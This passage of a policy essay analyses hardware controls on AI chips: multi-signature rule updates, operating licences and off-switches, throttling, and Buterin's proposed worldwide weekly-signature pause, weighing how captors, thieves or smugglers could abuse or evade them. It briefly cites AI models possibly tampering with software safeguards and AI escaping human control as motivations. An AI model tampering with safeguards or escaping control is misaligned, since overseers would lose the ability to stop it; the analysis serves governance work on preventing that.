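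The 10% figures are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because governments belong to alliances and put pressure on one another. If three of the five always vote together, anyone who captures that bloc has three signatures. An abusive rule then has a 10% chance of passing a three-of-five vote, the same as with a single controller. If the vote must be unanimous, the chance rises a hundredfold, but only to 0.1%.

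Technical failures may also be linked. If all five governments keep their keys in the same model of secure device, one flaw could expose every key, and requiring more signatures would not help. Fear after a serious AI accident might also lead five honest governments to sign, in the same week, a sweeping rule that none of them would have accepted a month earlier.

The approvers might also abuse the system without being captured, because some rules would benefit them. For example, all five approving countries might favor a rule that held back a sixth country's AI industry. A state that worried about this would want enough votes to block a rule alone, which is n − k + 1 votes if a rule needs k out of n. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. If a rule needs three votes out of five, a state with two votes cannot stop the other three from passing it.

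They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, which would move the system back towards requiring unanimity, with the failures that brings. Smaller states might have to share one approver. Splitting a large state's votes among several representatives would add little independence, since the state would have a strong incentive to make them vote together.

### When someone refuses to renew

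If an approver refuses to sign a new rule, the old rules stay in force. If an approver can also refuse to renew the old rules, every chip may stop when they expire. Rules that last three months need four renewals a year. If every renewal needed all five signatures, and each government had an independent 10% chance of refusing any given renewal, the chance of at least one worldwide lockdown within a year would be 88%. If any three governments could renew the rules, the chance would be 3.4%.

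An approver could deliberately withhold its signature to demand concessions. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could do more damage by refusing to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips.

So Aarne and Petrie propose requiring all the approvers to agree to change the rules, but only a smaller number, such as a majority, to extend the lifetime of the current version. That still leaves some room for blackmail, because if there are only three approvers, any two can block an extension and make demands of the third.

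Letting a single approver extend the rules' lifetime would prevent blackmail but make cheating easier. All five governments might agree on a stricter rule, and one might then secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, as does requiring chips to report their version, although a government can always claim that some of its chips are lost.

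Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Honest approvers could also cause a lockdown by mistake. If all five signed an update with a serious fault, chips everywhere might install it within weeks. The normal fix is to return to the previous version, but the device blocks older versions to stop owners from avoiding new rules. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues left open how chips could recover from a bad update without becoming less secure.

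### Computing that no update can take away

A baseline ruleset sets a minimum of computing that the chip always allows. Petrie and colleagues included one in their 2024 design to keep forced updates from gradually leading to more intrusive rules. An owner who disliked a new ruleset could switch permanently to the baseline, which would limit only how many chips could work together.

The result would resemble the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues described in their RAND report, except that the owner could choose which chips are in the group. These chips would confirm that their combined speed was below a fixed maximum, and would exchange very little data with chips outside the group. The limit on outside traffic could apply to an average over several days, so the owner could load a model quickly at the start of a job.

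With such a baseline, a hospital running a diagnostic model on 16 chips could keep running it even if a captor controlled all five approvers. But an AI company's 10,000-chip cluster would break up into small groups, and its training would stop. A captor could still cripple a large developer, but only by forcing every other large developer onto the baseline too, or by writing a rule that happened to affect only that one.

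The baseline protects owners only if it sits in firmware that no update can change, because someone who seized control of updates would otherwise delete it. But then nobody can fix a flaw in the baseline without the owner's help, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to help.

For example, suppose the baseline allows groups of 256 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and averaging 40% of that speed. One group would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a flaw let ten groups work as one, they would need less than four months. Training methods ten times as efficient would shorten the time about as much, even if the baseline worked perfectly.

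Petrie and Aarne say it is hard to decide how generous the baseline should be. If it is too generous, the main rules achieve little, and if it is too strict, owners might as well not have one. One possible guide is the number of chips without flexHEG devices. If anyone can build a cluster of a certain size from those chips, a baseline stricter than that adds little safety. They expect early versions of the device to have no baseline because it would be so hard to build. The first chips under forced updates might therefore also be the least protected against abuse.

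Approvers could also guarantee particular workloads instead of an amount of computing. They would sign a description of a workload, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards, and the chip would always allow it, even on a large cluster. A hospital that relied on a signed model could keep using it whatever later rules required. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips that only run finished models might work this way, and only developers would need further permission.

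Approvers cannot revoke the guarantee, so every chip would keep accepting a model even if people discovered its dangers long after its release. If individual states could sign their own workloads, they could also exempt themselves from rules they had agreed with others.

The chip must also recognise the exact model the approvers signed, so a hospital that retrained its model on new scans would probably need a new signature. The approvers would decide whose models were protected from later rules. Established companies would find it easier than newcomers to get their models approved.

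### Limits on later rules

The original flexHEG idea was also meant to make certain rules impossible. For example, no later ruleset could make chips report to an authority or add a kill switch. A permanent bottom layer of firmware would check each update and reject any that broke these limits, even if every approver had signed it.

To do this, engineers would need a formal language for writing the rules, and precise definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" or "kill switch". Petrie and colleagues explain that the language must be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what a rule could do. The bottom layer also has to be right the first time. They consider all this infeasible for early versions, and add that governments might not choose to restrict themselves even if they could.

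Davidad is more hopeful that software can be made without flaws. From 2013 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a project that used mathematical proof to build software without exploitable bugs, and Davidad expects AI to make such proofs much easier to produce. That could largely solve the problem of flaws that nobody can patch.

Proof helps less with the definitions, because it shows only that a program meets its specification. Somebody still has to write a specification for a goal such as "no ruleset may disadvantage a particular state", and the rule against models with more than 200 experts shows how difficult that would be.

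A simpler limit would be much easier to define. The permanent firmware could contain a single rule, a cap on training, and accept only a new value between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Someone who seized every key could then lower the cap to 10^25 for everyone, but could not add reporting or turn off a hospital's chips. This would be close to a narrow mechanism. However, approvers could not respond to a danger unrelated to the size of training runs, or close a loophole in how the chips count operations.

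Another fairly simple limit for engineers to state is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie note that governments could get almost the same effect by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them something. Voluntary updates would need no complicated language, and a captor could not use them to take away anything that owners already had. But a captor might still bundle a permission that owners badly needed with a duty to report their work.

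Letting owners refuse updates would greatly weaken enforcement. If the first firmware failed to block something it should, nobody could make owners install the fix. Governments also could not tighten the rules when they discovered a new danger, so they would have to start with strict ones. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a major AI accident, chips might block all work above a moderate size, and approvers would then add exceptions one by one. The approvers would have considerable power from the first day, because every new kind of large job would need their permission. They could approve work that their own companies wanted to do and delay a rival's.

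Petrie and colleagues conclude that having no forced updates would probably best keep to the spirit of the original idea. The devices would instead verify owners' claims, and perhaps enforce owners' binding commitments. For example, two rival laboratories could each lock their chips to the same training limit for six months and agree to renew after four months. If one failed to renew, the other would have two months' warning before the limit ended.

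Neither laboratory would want to lock its chips first, so they could take turns, each locking a tenth of its chips at a time. No outside key could tighten or extend the limit. The limit would not apply to a third laboratory that refused to join, or to a terrorist group with stolen chips.

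## Operating licences and off-switches for individual chips

An operating licence is a signed permission for one chip to do a limited amount of work. An authority that learned a chip had been stolen could stop it by refusing to issue its next licence, which a voluntary commitment cannot do. The authority could just as easily refuse licences to a newspaper or a foreign hospital, so licensing is the clearest case of general remote control.

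### Why the switch works by withholding permission

An owner or a thief can block any command to stop, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that is off by default. It works only if it has recently received a valid licence. An owner who blocks the licences stops only their own chip, and they cannot forge new ones without the issuing authority's private key.

Kulp and colleagues call this scheme "offline licensing" in the same RAND report that described the fixed set. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can fetch a licence on another computer and load it by hand. O'Gara and colleagues divide the scheme into three parts. The licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work (in clock cycles or energy used, for example), and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

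In RAND's version, the chip then falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. A job that took 10 seconds would take nearly 17 minutes, and DeepSeek-V3's 57 days of training would take more than 15 years. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, which let buyers of some server processors pay later to unlock extra features. That product shows that a chipmaker can tie hardware functions to a licence, but customers who paid nothing extra still had a working processor. Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* that Intel is discontinuing it.

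CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS suggests refusing licences to owners who acquired chips in breach of an export agreement, and to users who refuse to take part in legally required verification. Refusing licences to the second group would remove the main safeguard of workload attestation, which is that a chip keeps working even if its owner refuses to report.

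CNAS also points out that governments need not use these features as soon as chips have them. That makes the off-switch easier to accept at first, but a later government could start refusing licences without changing any hardware.

### A version that existing chips could run

Some chips already in use may have everything a simple version needs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and deliver it as a firmware update. The H100 appears to have the essential security features, including protection against loading older firmware.

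Each licence would be a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number, an allowance and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, that would last about a week. The chip accepts a licence only if the identity number matches, the signature is valid, and the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then records the licence number so that the owner can't use the file twice, and starts counting down the allowance.

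The record has to go in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits to spare. If each licence used up one of 100 bits, a chip with a three-year life could use a new licence only once every 11 days on average. A regulator could not require daily renewal, even if the danger were urgent.

The firmware would contain the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer could replace the regulator by updating the firmware. Petrie thinks manufacturers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might avoid refusals that would bring bad publicity. Petrie thinks they could still distribute licences that the regulator had approved.

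### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker with physical access might bypass a single lock, so Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of them on each chip. Each lock, called a security block, controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number for one-time use, and the owner sends it to the authoriser.
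3. The authoriser uses its private key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the licence with a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The one-time number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block gets two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences, although Petrie's paper gives a figure ten times as high. The chance that a new number matches any of the old ones would then be about 1 in 10^26.

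Each block has roughly 40,000 transistors, including a signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. To unlock one chip by editing its circuits, an attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes right next to parts that must keep working. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

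Because the keys are part of the circuitry, nobody, including the manufacturer, can replace the authoriser with new firmware. If the authoriser became abusive, or a thief copied its key, the chips already made would depend on that key permanently. The thousands of locks that hinder a smuggler would also hinder an honest owner trying to get around an unjust refusal. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work, and no update could repair it.

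Petrie does not address how to make authorisation decisions, and mentions only that domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement could make them. The circuits would work equally well whether the regulator using them was careful or vindictive.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

An authority could also slow a chip down without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) places the controls in circuits that software can't reach, partly because AI models might tamper with software safeguards. On a simulated A100, the controls restricted the chip's use of its own fast memory. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

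The controls can also target particular kinds of work. Shrinking the L2 cache, fast memory shared by the whole chip, slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of an answer. Making the cache respond more slowly mainly slowed the writing.

An 80% cut is much milder than RAND's 99%. A hospital's 10-second analysis of a scan would take 50 seconds, which is annoying but tolerable. But a small slowdown may be easier to abuse than a shutdown. An official who would not dare to switch off a newspaper's computers might slow them by 10%, and the newspaper might have trouble telling the slowdown from a fault.

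Ma and Forzani do not specify who would control the trigger. They consider a signed command from a trusted authority as one option, but acknowledge that an AI model or a hostile person might try to block it. The design would work against an uncooperative owner only if the chip needed an unexpired licence to run at full speed.

### The case for licences

Smuggling is the most immediate reason to license chips. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a trade to China worth billions of dollars. Castro opposes licences in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* but gives a good example of what they could do. If an Indian company bought 10,000 chips from Nvidia and resold them to a Chinese firm, Nvidia or the US government could make the chips useless by refusing further licences.

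Somebody would still have to discover the resale, because the Indian company could keep requesting licences as the registered owner and pass them on to the Chinese firm. Petrie's 2024 design relies on surprise inspections to prevent this. If inspectors found 1,000 of the 10,000 chips missing, the regulator would stop issuing licences for the missing chips. Location checks could reveal the resale sooner.

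Operating licences could also let governments respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the chips were made. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. A fixed limit on links might not affect that method, but an authority could stop licensing large clusters while experts investigated.

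AI companies are building their own, faster ways to stop their AI systems. OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But this procedure covers only OpenAI's systems, and it works only if OpenAI chooses to use it.

Licences also let an authority act on information that no chip can detect, such as an intelligence report that a company designing proteins secretly works for a foreign weapons programme. The authority can refuse that company a licence without restricting honest drug companies. CNAS expects this to benefit trade, because a government that could cut off particular misusers would have less reason to ban sales to whole countries.

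### How a captor could use them

Under Petrie's 2024 scheme, owners send the regulator a list of their chips' identity numbers, and the regulator may also ask who the owners are, where the chips are and what they are used for. If licences lasted a week and a newspaper had none in reserve, an official could stop its chips within days by leaving its application unanswered. Even a regulator that approved every application would build up a detailed record of who was using AI chips and why.

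Foreign buyers could be harmed even if the United States never refused a licence. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries depended on American chips, its government would know that the United States could stop the chips within days, and might change its policy on trade or defence to avoid the risk. Ansari considers this leverage the main objection to remote disablement. Castro adds that American officials have objected to China having the same power. The Biden administration warned that China might remotely access or disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports.

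Stealing the licensing key would mostly help smugglers. The thief could sign licences for any chip that accepted the key, but could not stop other people's chips from working, because the real authority would keep issuing licences.

The 2024 design has an exception that Petrie does not discuss. A chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than the last one it used, so a thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number. If an owner's system loaded it, the chip would reject every genuine licence from then on. Engineers could prevent this by making the chip refuse large jumps in the numbering, and the random numbers in the 2025 design avoid the problem.

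Destroying every copy of the key would be far worse for owners, because every chip that needed a licence would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, but each copy is another target for thieves.

An outage could have the same effect for a few days. Under the 2025 design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. If a storm cut off a hospital's power and internet, the hospital would need a new licence before its chips could restart, even if it already had a month-long one. For emergencies, Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them in on storage devices.

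### The argument between Nvidia, China and Washington

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 had a hidden switch.

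Nvidia denied having any backdoors. In August it set out its position more fully in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a kill switch would create a single point of failure for hackers to exploit in chips that also run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. The company compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it had sold.

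The point about a single failure is strong, because the loss of one key could stop every chip that relied on it. But Nvidia was mainly attacking secret controls, and CNAS and Petrie propose a documented one. A buyer would know about the licence in advance, but might have little choice. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes extending export controls only to less secure chips, and lists offline licensing among the features that could make a chip secure enough. Some foreign buyers would then have to accept a chip with an off-switch or go without.

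Nvidia also said it supports monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. That distinction looks weaker now that the company plans to require foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence. The tool reports on chips but does not disable them, so it does not break the promise about kill switches. However, Nvidia controls the firmware, so it could break the promise later, by choice or on a government's orders.

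Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing would raise the cost of American chips without adding anything customers want, which would send buyers to foreign competitors. Castro considers fixed sets much narrower and far less controversial. The H20 dispute offers some support for this view, because Nvidia had to answer to China's regulator about a switch that nobody had shown to exist. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the regulator's suspicions are a poor guide to how buyers in Germany or India would react.

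PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a growing debate over whether the United States is doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. That debate may strengthen the case for Bill Foster's planned licensing bill.

### More signatures and separate keys

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence. As with shared control of rules or location servers, a majority requirement keeps any one government from locking or unlocking chips alone, whereas unanimity would let any one government stop every chip.

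Enforcement would also be slower. With signatures required from four of six regulators, a regulator that discovered a theft would have to persuade two others to act on its evidence. If that evidence came from secret intelligence, the regulator might be unwilling to share it.

Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if a key were stolen or destroyed. If a million chips were divided into 50 equal batches, a thief with one key could unlock only 20,000 chips, and destroying a key would stop only that many. Separate keys would barely weaken enforcement, but they would not protect against the authority, which holds all 50. They could even help someone who had captured the authority if each batch went to a single customer, because deliberately losing that customer's key would permanently disable its chips.

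### Longer licences

As with location checks, a longer renewal period gives honest owners more time to deal with a failure, but it also lets a laboratory that has lost its authorisation for good reason run its chips for longer. The figures below assume that owners renew on the last day, renewal dates are evenly spread, and nobody switches the chips off. The last column is for a cluster like DeepSeek's whose owner has just renewed.

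| Licence length | Chips stopped by a three-day outage | Share of DeepSeek-V3's training the owner could still complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All | 2% |
| 7 days | 43% | 12% |
| 30 days | 10% | 53% |
| 90 days | 3% | All |

Owners could protect themselves better by renewing early. A hospital that renewed its 90-day licences every 30 days would always have at least 60 days left, which might be enough to get an emergency court order or buy other chips. But an authority trying to stop a dangerous training method would have to wait just as long for the licences to expire.

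Longer licences would help thieves much less under the 2025 design, because unplugging a chip to move it resets its allowance to zero. Under the 2024 design, a thief could use any spare licences stored with the chip. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles rather than days, so an unused licence never expires. A stockpile could keep chips running in a hospital during a long outage, or in a defiant laboratory during an emergency halt. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for proof that owners have used their old licences before issuing more, which would make the halt more effective but leave the hospital less prepared for an outage.

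### Licences that any one of several states can issue

Letting any one of several states issue a complete licence would protect companies much better against unfair refusals. Each of Petrie's security blocks could, for example, store five public keys and accept a signature that matched any of them. A chip would then stop only if all five states refused. A company refused a licence by Washington could apply to Brussels or New Delhi, and no chips would stop if one state lost its keys or servers. According to Ansari, proposals to require agreement among several jurisdictions before disabling a chip exist only as concepts, without detailed designs.

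This arrangement would also weaken enforcement more than any of the others, because a smuggler would need only one friendly government and a thief only one stolen key. How much enforcement remained would depend on which states could issue licences. If they were the United States and four close allies, they could still disable chips smuggled to China if all five agreed. A foreign buyer would be safe from pressure by the United States alone but not from pressure by all five. If China were one of the five, it could license any chip that reached its territory, so the system would no longer enforce export controls against it. The five states could still disable chips held by a terrorist group or criminal gang that none of them wanted to help.

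An emergency halt would be especially fragile. If four states stopped licensing large clusters after a dangerous discovery, the fifth could keep licensing its own companies and sell licences to foreign ones. It would be most tempted to do this just after its rivals had stopped, when it had the most to gain. The halt would probably last only if the other states could punish the one that broke it, and they could not use the chips to do so.

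Graded throttling might allow a compromise. Any one state could license a chip to run at a fifth of its normal speed, but full speed would require signatures from three of the five. A hospital cut off by a hostile majority could keep running its chips at the reduced speed as long as one state supported it. A smuggler with a friendly government would get the same reduced speed, and would need at least five times as many chips to match a fully licensed cluster. Large developers would have less protection. A training run like DeepSeek-V3's would take 285 days instead of 57, so three states acting together could still ruin a company that depended on keeping up with its rivals. They could also do this to one company while licensing all the others, unless each signature had to cover every chip or none.

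## Buterin's proposal for a pause that cannot single out one chip

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggested in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI hardware should run only if three international bodies signed a permission for it every week. The same signatures would work on all such hardware everywhere, so the signers could stop all of it at once but could not stop only the chips of one newspaper, company or country.

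The title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to central authorities. A worldwide off-switch fits awkwardly with that aim, and Buterin proposes it with reservations.

### When Buterin would want a pause

Buterin wrote the essay in response to critics who argued that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, too soon for defensive technology to be enough. They wanted regulation to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin's first choice is legal liability for people who use, offer or develop AI, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. He proposes the hardware pause in case something "more muscular" is needed.

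The pause is meant to cut the world's available computing by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time, for example if an AI close to superintelligence began to act in ways that risked catastrophe. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. A 90% cut would have left 1.6 million, and a 99% cut would have left 160,000, which is still 78 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. So the pause would hold back the largest projects, but anyone who could gather enough of the remaining chips could still train today's ordinary models.

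Buterin accepts that gap to leave consumer hardware alone and to avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries. The nuisance of fetching signatures every week should also discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

### One message for every device

Buterin describes the scheme in a few sentences and leaves out the engineering. A simple version could work like this:

1. Each of the three bodies uses its own private key to sign the same message, such as "industrial AI hardware may run in week 12 of 2030".
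2. The bodies publish their signatures, and anyone can copy them.
3. The owner passes the signatures to a security chip inside the hardware.
4. The security chip checks them against three public keys, which are the same in every device, and checks the week against its clock.
5. If all three signatures are valid, the hardware runs until the end of that week.

The signed message in Buterin's proposal doesn't identify a device, so the same message works on every chip, whether in Ohio or Shenzhen. In Petrie's 2025 design, each operating licence is issued in response to a random number from one lock on one chip, so the authority can refuse a licence to an individual chip. Over five years, a million chips would need trillions of these licences, while Buterin's scheme would need 780 signatures for the whole world.

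The signers also don't need to know who owns a chip or where it is. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Scott Alexander's "Plan A," China and the United States would both know where all the chips were, so that neither could cheat on a deal.

Sending every chip the same message makes it harder to stop owners from reusing old permissions. If the security chip only remembered the number of the last week it had accepted, a device that had spent a year in a warehouse could run for a year of the pause on 52 old messages. The security chip therefore needs a clock that keeps time without mains power and that the owner can't set back. Having each chip generate a random number for signers to include in their reply would avoid the need for a clock, but signers could then refuse to answer a particular chip.

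The signers could also cheat by announcing a pause, then secretly signing the weekly message and giving it only to a favoured army. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that the hardware could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy and that is very hard to alter. The proof would let the security chip confirm publication without downloading the whole record. The army could then use the message only if everyone else could read it too.

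Whoever controls the security chip's firmware could still single out chips by adding a list of serial numbers to reject. A manufacturer could also make one batch that accepts a second, secret key, which would exempt its buyer from any pause. The scheme applies equally to all owners only if the checks and keys are fixed in the circuitry and inspectors can confirm that every batch is the same.

### What the signers could not do

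Suppose an official at one of the three bodies wanted to punish a newspaper that rented chips in Malaysia. Withholding a signature would stop the newspaper's chips along with those of every hospital, bank and AI company that used industrial hardware, so the official could not do it quietly or blame a technical fault at one address.

The signers also could not stop a smuggler, because chips resold to a Chinese firm would run on the same published signatures as before. A laboratory that broke a treaty on AI training would keep its permission too, unless the signers thought the breach serious enough to stop the world's data centres. Courts, inspectors and export officials would have to deal with smuggling and lesser breaches.

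Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. He criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then force limits on China. He is also not trying to improve export controls, which in his view rest on trusting "our side" and not the other.

### The price of stopping everyone

Sixteen million H100-equivalents earn about $5.4 billion a week at the rent DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour. Halting them for a year would cost about $280 billion in rent, plus the losses of the people who relied on the chips. An official who wanted to idle one company's 10,000 chips would have to idle 1,600 times as many.

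A pause that cannot single out one chip should deter casual abuse, because the signers' own countries would suffer too. But a government whose country had few AI chips would lose much less than the United States, and the staff of an international body might personally lose nothing.

The same cost could deter a justified pause. Suppose experts saw a 5% chance that a new type of AI would escape human control. A pause might well be worth $280 billion, but officials would have to impose a certain and visible loss to avoid a disaster that probably would not happen. They would be tempted to wait for better evidence, perhaps for too long. A smaller danger, such as one company releasing a model that helped criminals, would almost never justify a pause.

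Better tools for checking what chips are doing could make an international pause less disruptive, but they don't combine easily with Buterin's scheme. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. But to reopen only the data centres that had passed a check, the signers would need a permission that worked for some chips and not others, which is the selective power that Buterin wants to avoid.

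Slowing every chip equally would do less harm than stopping them all, and would still treat every owner the same. If hardware without current signatures ran at a tenth of its normal speed, a hospital's 10-second scan analysis would take 100 seconds, and DeepSeek-V3's 57-day training run would take 570 days. This 90% cut would meet the lower end of Buterin's target, but a company could make up the lost speed by using ten times as many chips.

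### Holding the world's chips hostage

Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by withholding its signature. One cautious body could act in a real emergency while the other two hesitated, but it could also demand concessions in return for signing, as an approver could by refusing to renew a ruleset.

At least one signer must have no military affiliation, which makes it harder for military powers to agree among themselves to keep the chips running through a dangerous period. The requirement does nothing to prevent blackmail, because a civilian body could withhold its signature just as easily.

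An outage or a lost key could also stop the chips by accident, as with other permissions that expire, and they would all stop together because they share a weekly deadline. The bodies could publish each message a week early to allow time for repairs, but then a pause would take between one and two weeks to begin. Buterin does not say how a body would replace a lost key.

### Who would gain from a general halt

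The deterrent fails against a party whose own chips would keep working. Suppose a pause left 160,000 H100-equivalents running around the world, mostly in scattered consumer devices, and one state had secretly kept another 160,000 without security chips. The secret chips would go from about 1% of the world's working computing power before the pause to half during it, and they might form the only large cluster. If that state also controlled one of the three signers, it could start the pause itself.

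Buterin thinks militaries are realistically the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety rules. This is one reason to prefer a pause enforced by hardware to one imposed by legal order, since officials could grant exceptions to an order one by one. But a defence ministry could avoid the hardware pause by ordering AI chips made without the security chip. Random inspections would catch this only if inspectors could enter military data centres, which governments rarely allow.

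Chips made outside the agreement would cause the same problem. If Nvidia fitted the security chip and Huawei did not, a pause would mainly stop American hardware, so the United States and China would both have to take part before either could safely use the pause.

A pause would not affect older chips, which would remain a significant share of the world's computing capacity for some years. If every new chip had the device from a certain date, capacity doubled each year and nobody retired an old chip, the old ones would still make up 10% of capacity after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6. A pause before those points could not reach Buterin's targets. He also expects consumer hardware to catch up, with a laptop able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps".

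### The Global Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a plan with a similar name, the "Compute Pause Button", that would give its operators much more power over individual owners. It would stop only training runs above a threshold, which experts would revise regularly as AI methods became more efficient. The plan combines chip licences, registers of chip owners, identity checks on cloud customers, export controls and limits on chip production.

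An authority would normally approve licence renewals automatically. It could refuse renewal if the chip had moved to a prohibited country, had links to a "disallowed actor" or came under new export controls. That last condition means a government could sell a chip legally, change its trade policy and then let the chip's licence expire.

| | Buterin | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a permission covers | All industrial AI hardware for one week | Particular chips, up to a set amount of work or time |
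| Who grants it | Three international bodies together | A national regulator or treaty body |
| What the grantor has to know | Nothing about the owner | The chip's owner, location and declared use |
| Can it stop a smuggled chip? | Only by stopping them all | Yes |
| Can it stop one newspaper's chips? | Only by stopping them all | Yes |
| What happens to a hospital in a pause | Its industrial AI hardware stops | It can carry on if the authority renews its licences |

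The hospital is better off under the second plan as long as the authority is honest. Officials would also find it easier to order a targeted pause in time, because it harms fewer people. If someone captured the authority, the hospital would be safer under Buterin's plan, where cutting it off would mean cutting off everyone. The registers in the second plan would also help that person find targets. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that governments could restrict cloud services, and even electricity or internet connections, for owners who did not comply with the chip register.

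### Replies and Buterin's later position

Within days of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #99* (2025), an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI. He agreed that liability would not be enough, but disputed that militaries were the main danger and did not expect them to train their own leading models soon. More broadly, he argued that Buterin's "allergy" to central authority and enforced coordination would prevent the approach from solving the biggest problems. This criticism applies better to the rest of the essay than to the pause, which would let three bodies stop most of the world's AI computing.

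Another critic wrote on X that a pause on this scale was naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be hard but thought it easier than other kinds of pause, because governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. A state that wanted to defect would then have to spend months making new hardware rather than flip a few switches in secret. This is a good answer if nearly all chips have the device, but a state with a hidden stock of chips without it could defect on the first day.

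Buterin was still defending the idea in December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a halt to building large AI data centres. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reported that Buterin would rather prepare to cut computing by 90–99% at a critical moment than merely slow down straight away. By November 2026 he seems to have become more open to acting early, since *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported that he backed slowing the data-centre race. The same month, the University of Montreal AI researcher David Krueger argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that stopping AI means targeting the chips.

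Buterin still distrusts small groups. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he attacks a plan in which safety-minded companies would race ahead, pause among themselves just before AI became dangerous, and release a safe version before their rivals caught up. He objects that people on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are the good guys. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists his alternatives as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. The last two could include a weekly signature for all chips, but the article does not mention one.

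## Two controls that were deployed: Nvidia's mining limiter and Greek phone switches

Buterin's pause has not been built, and neither have most of the other designs for controlling AI chips. Two older controls, in other kinds of hardware, went into use and failed in well-documented ways. Nvidia put one into graphics cards in 2021 to slow a single kind of computation. The Swedish company Ericsson built the other into phone switches so that police could listen to suspects' calls, and in 2004 intruders used it to spy on the Greek government.

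### A limit on one task

Nvidia's control was aimed at mining on Ethereum, the network Buterin co-founded. In 2021 Ethereum still relied on miners, who earned coins by having their computers guess the answers to puzzles millions of times a second. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. Graphics cards were good at this work, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any.

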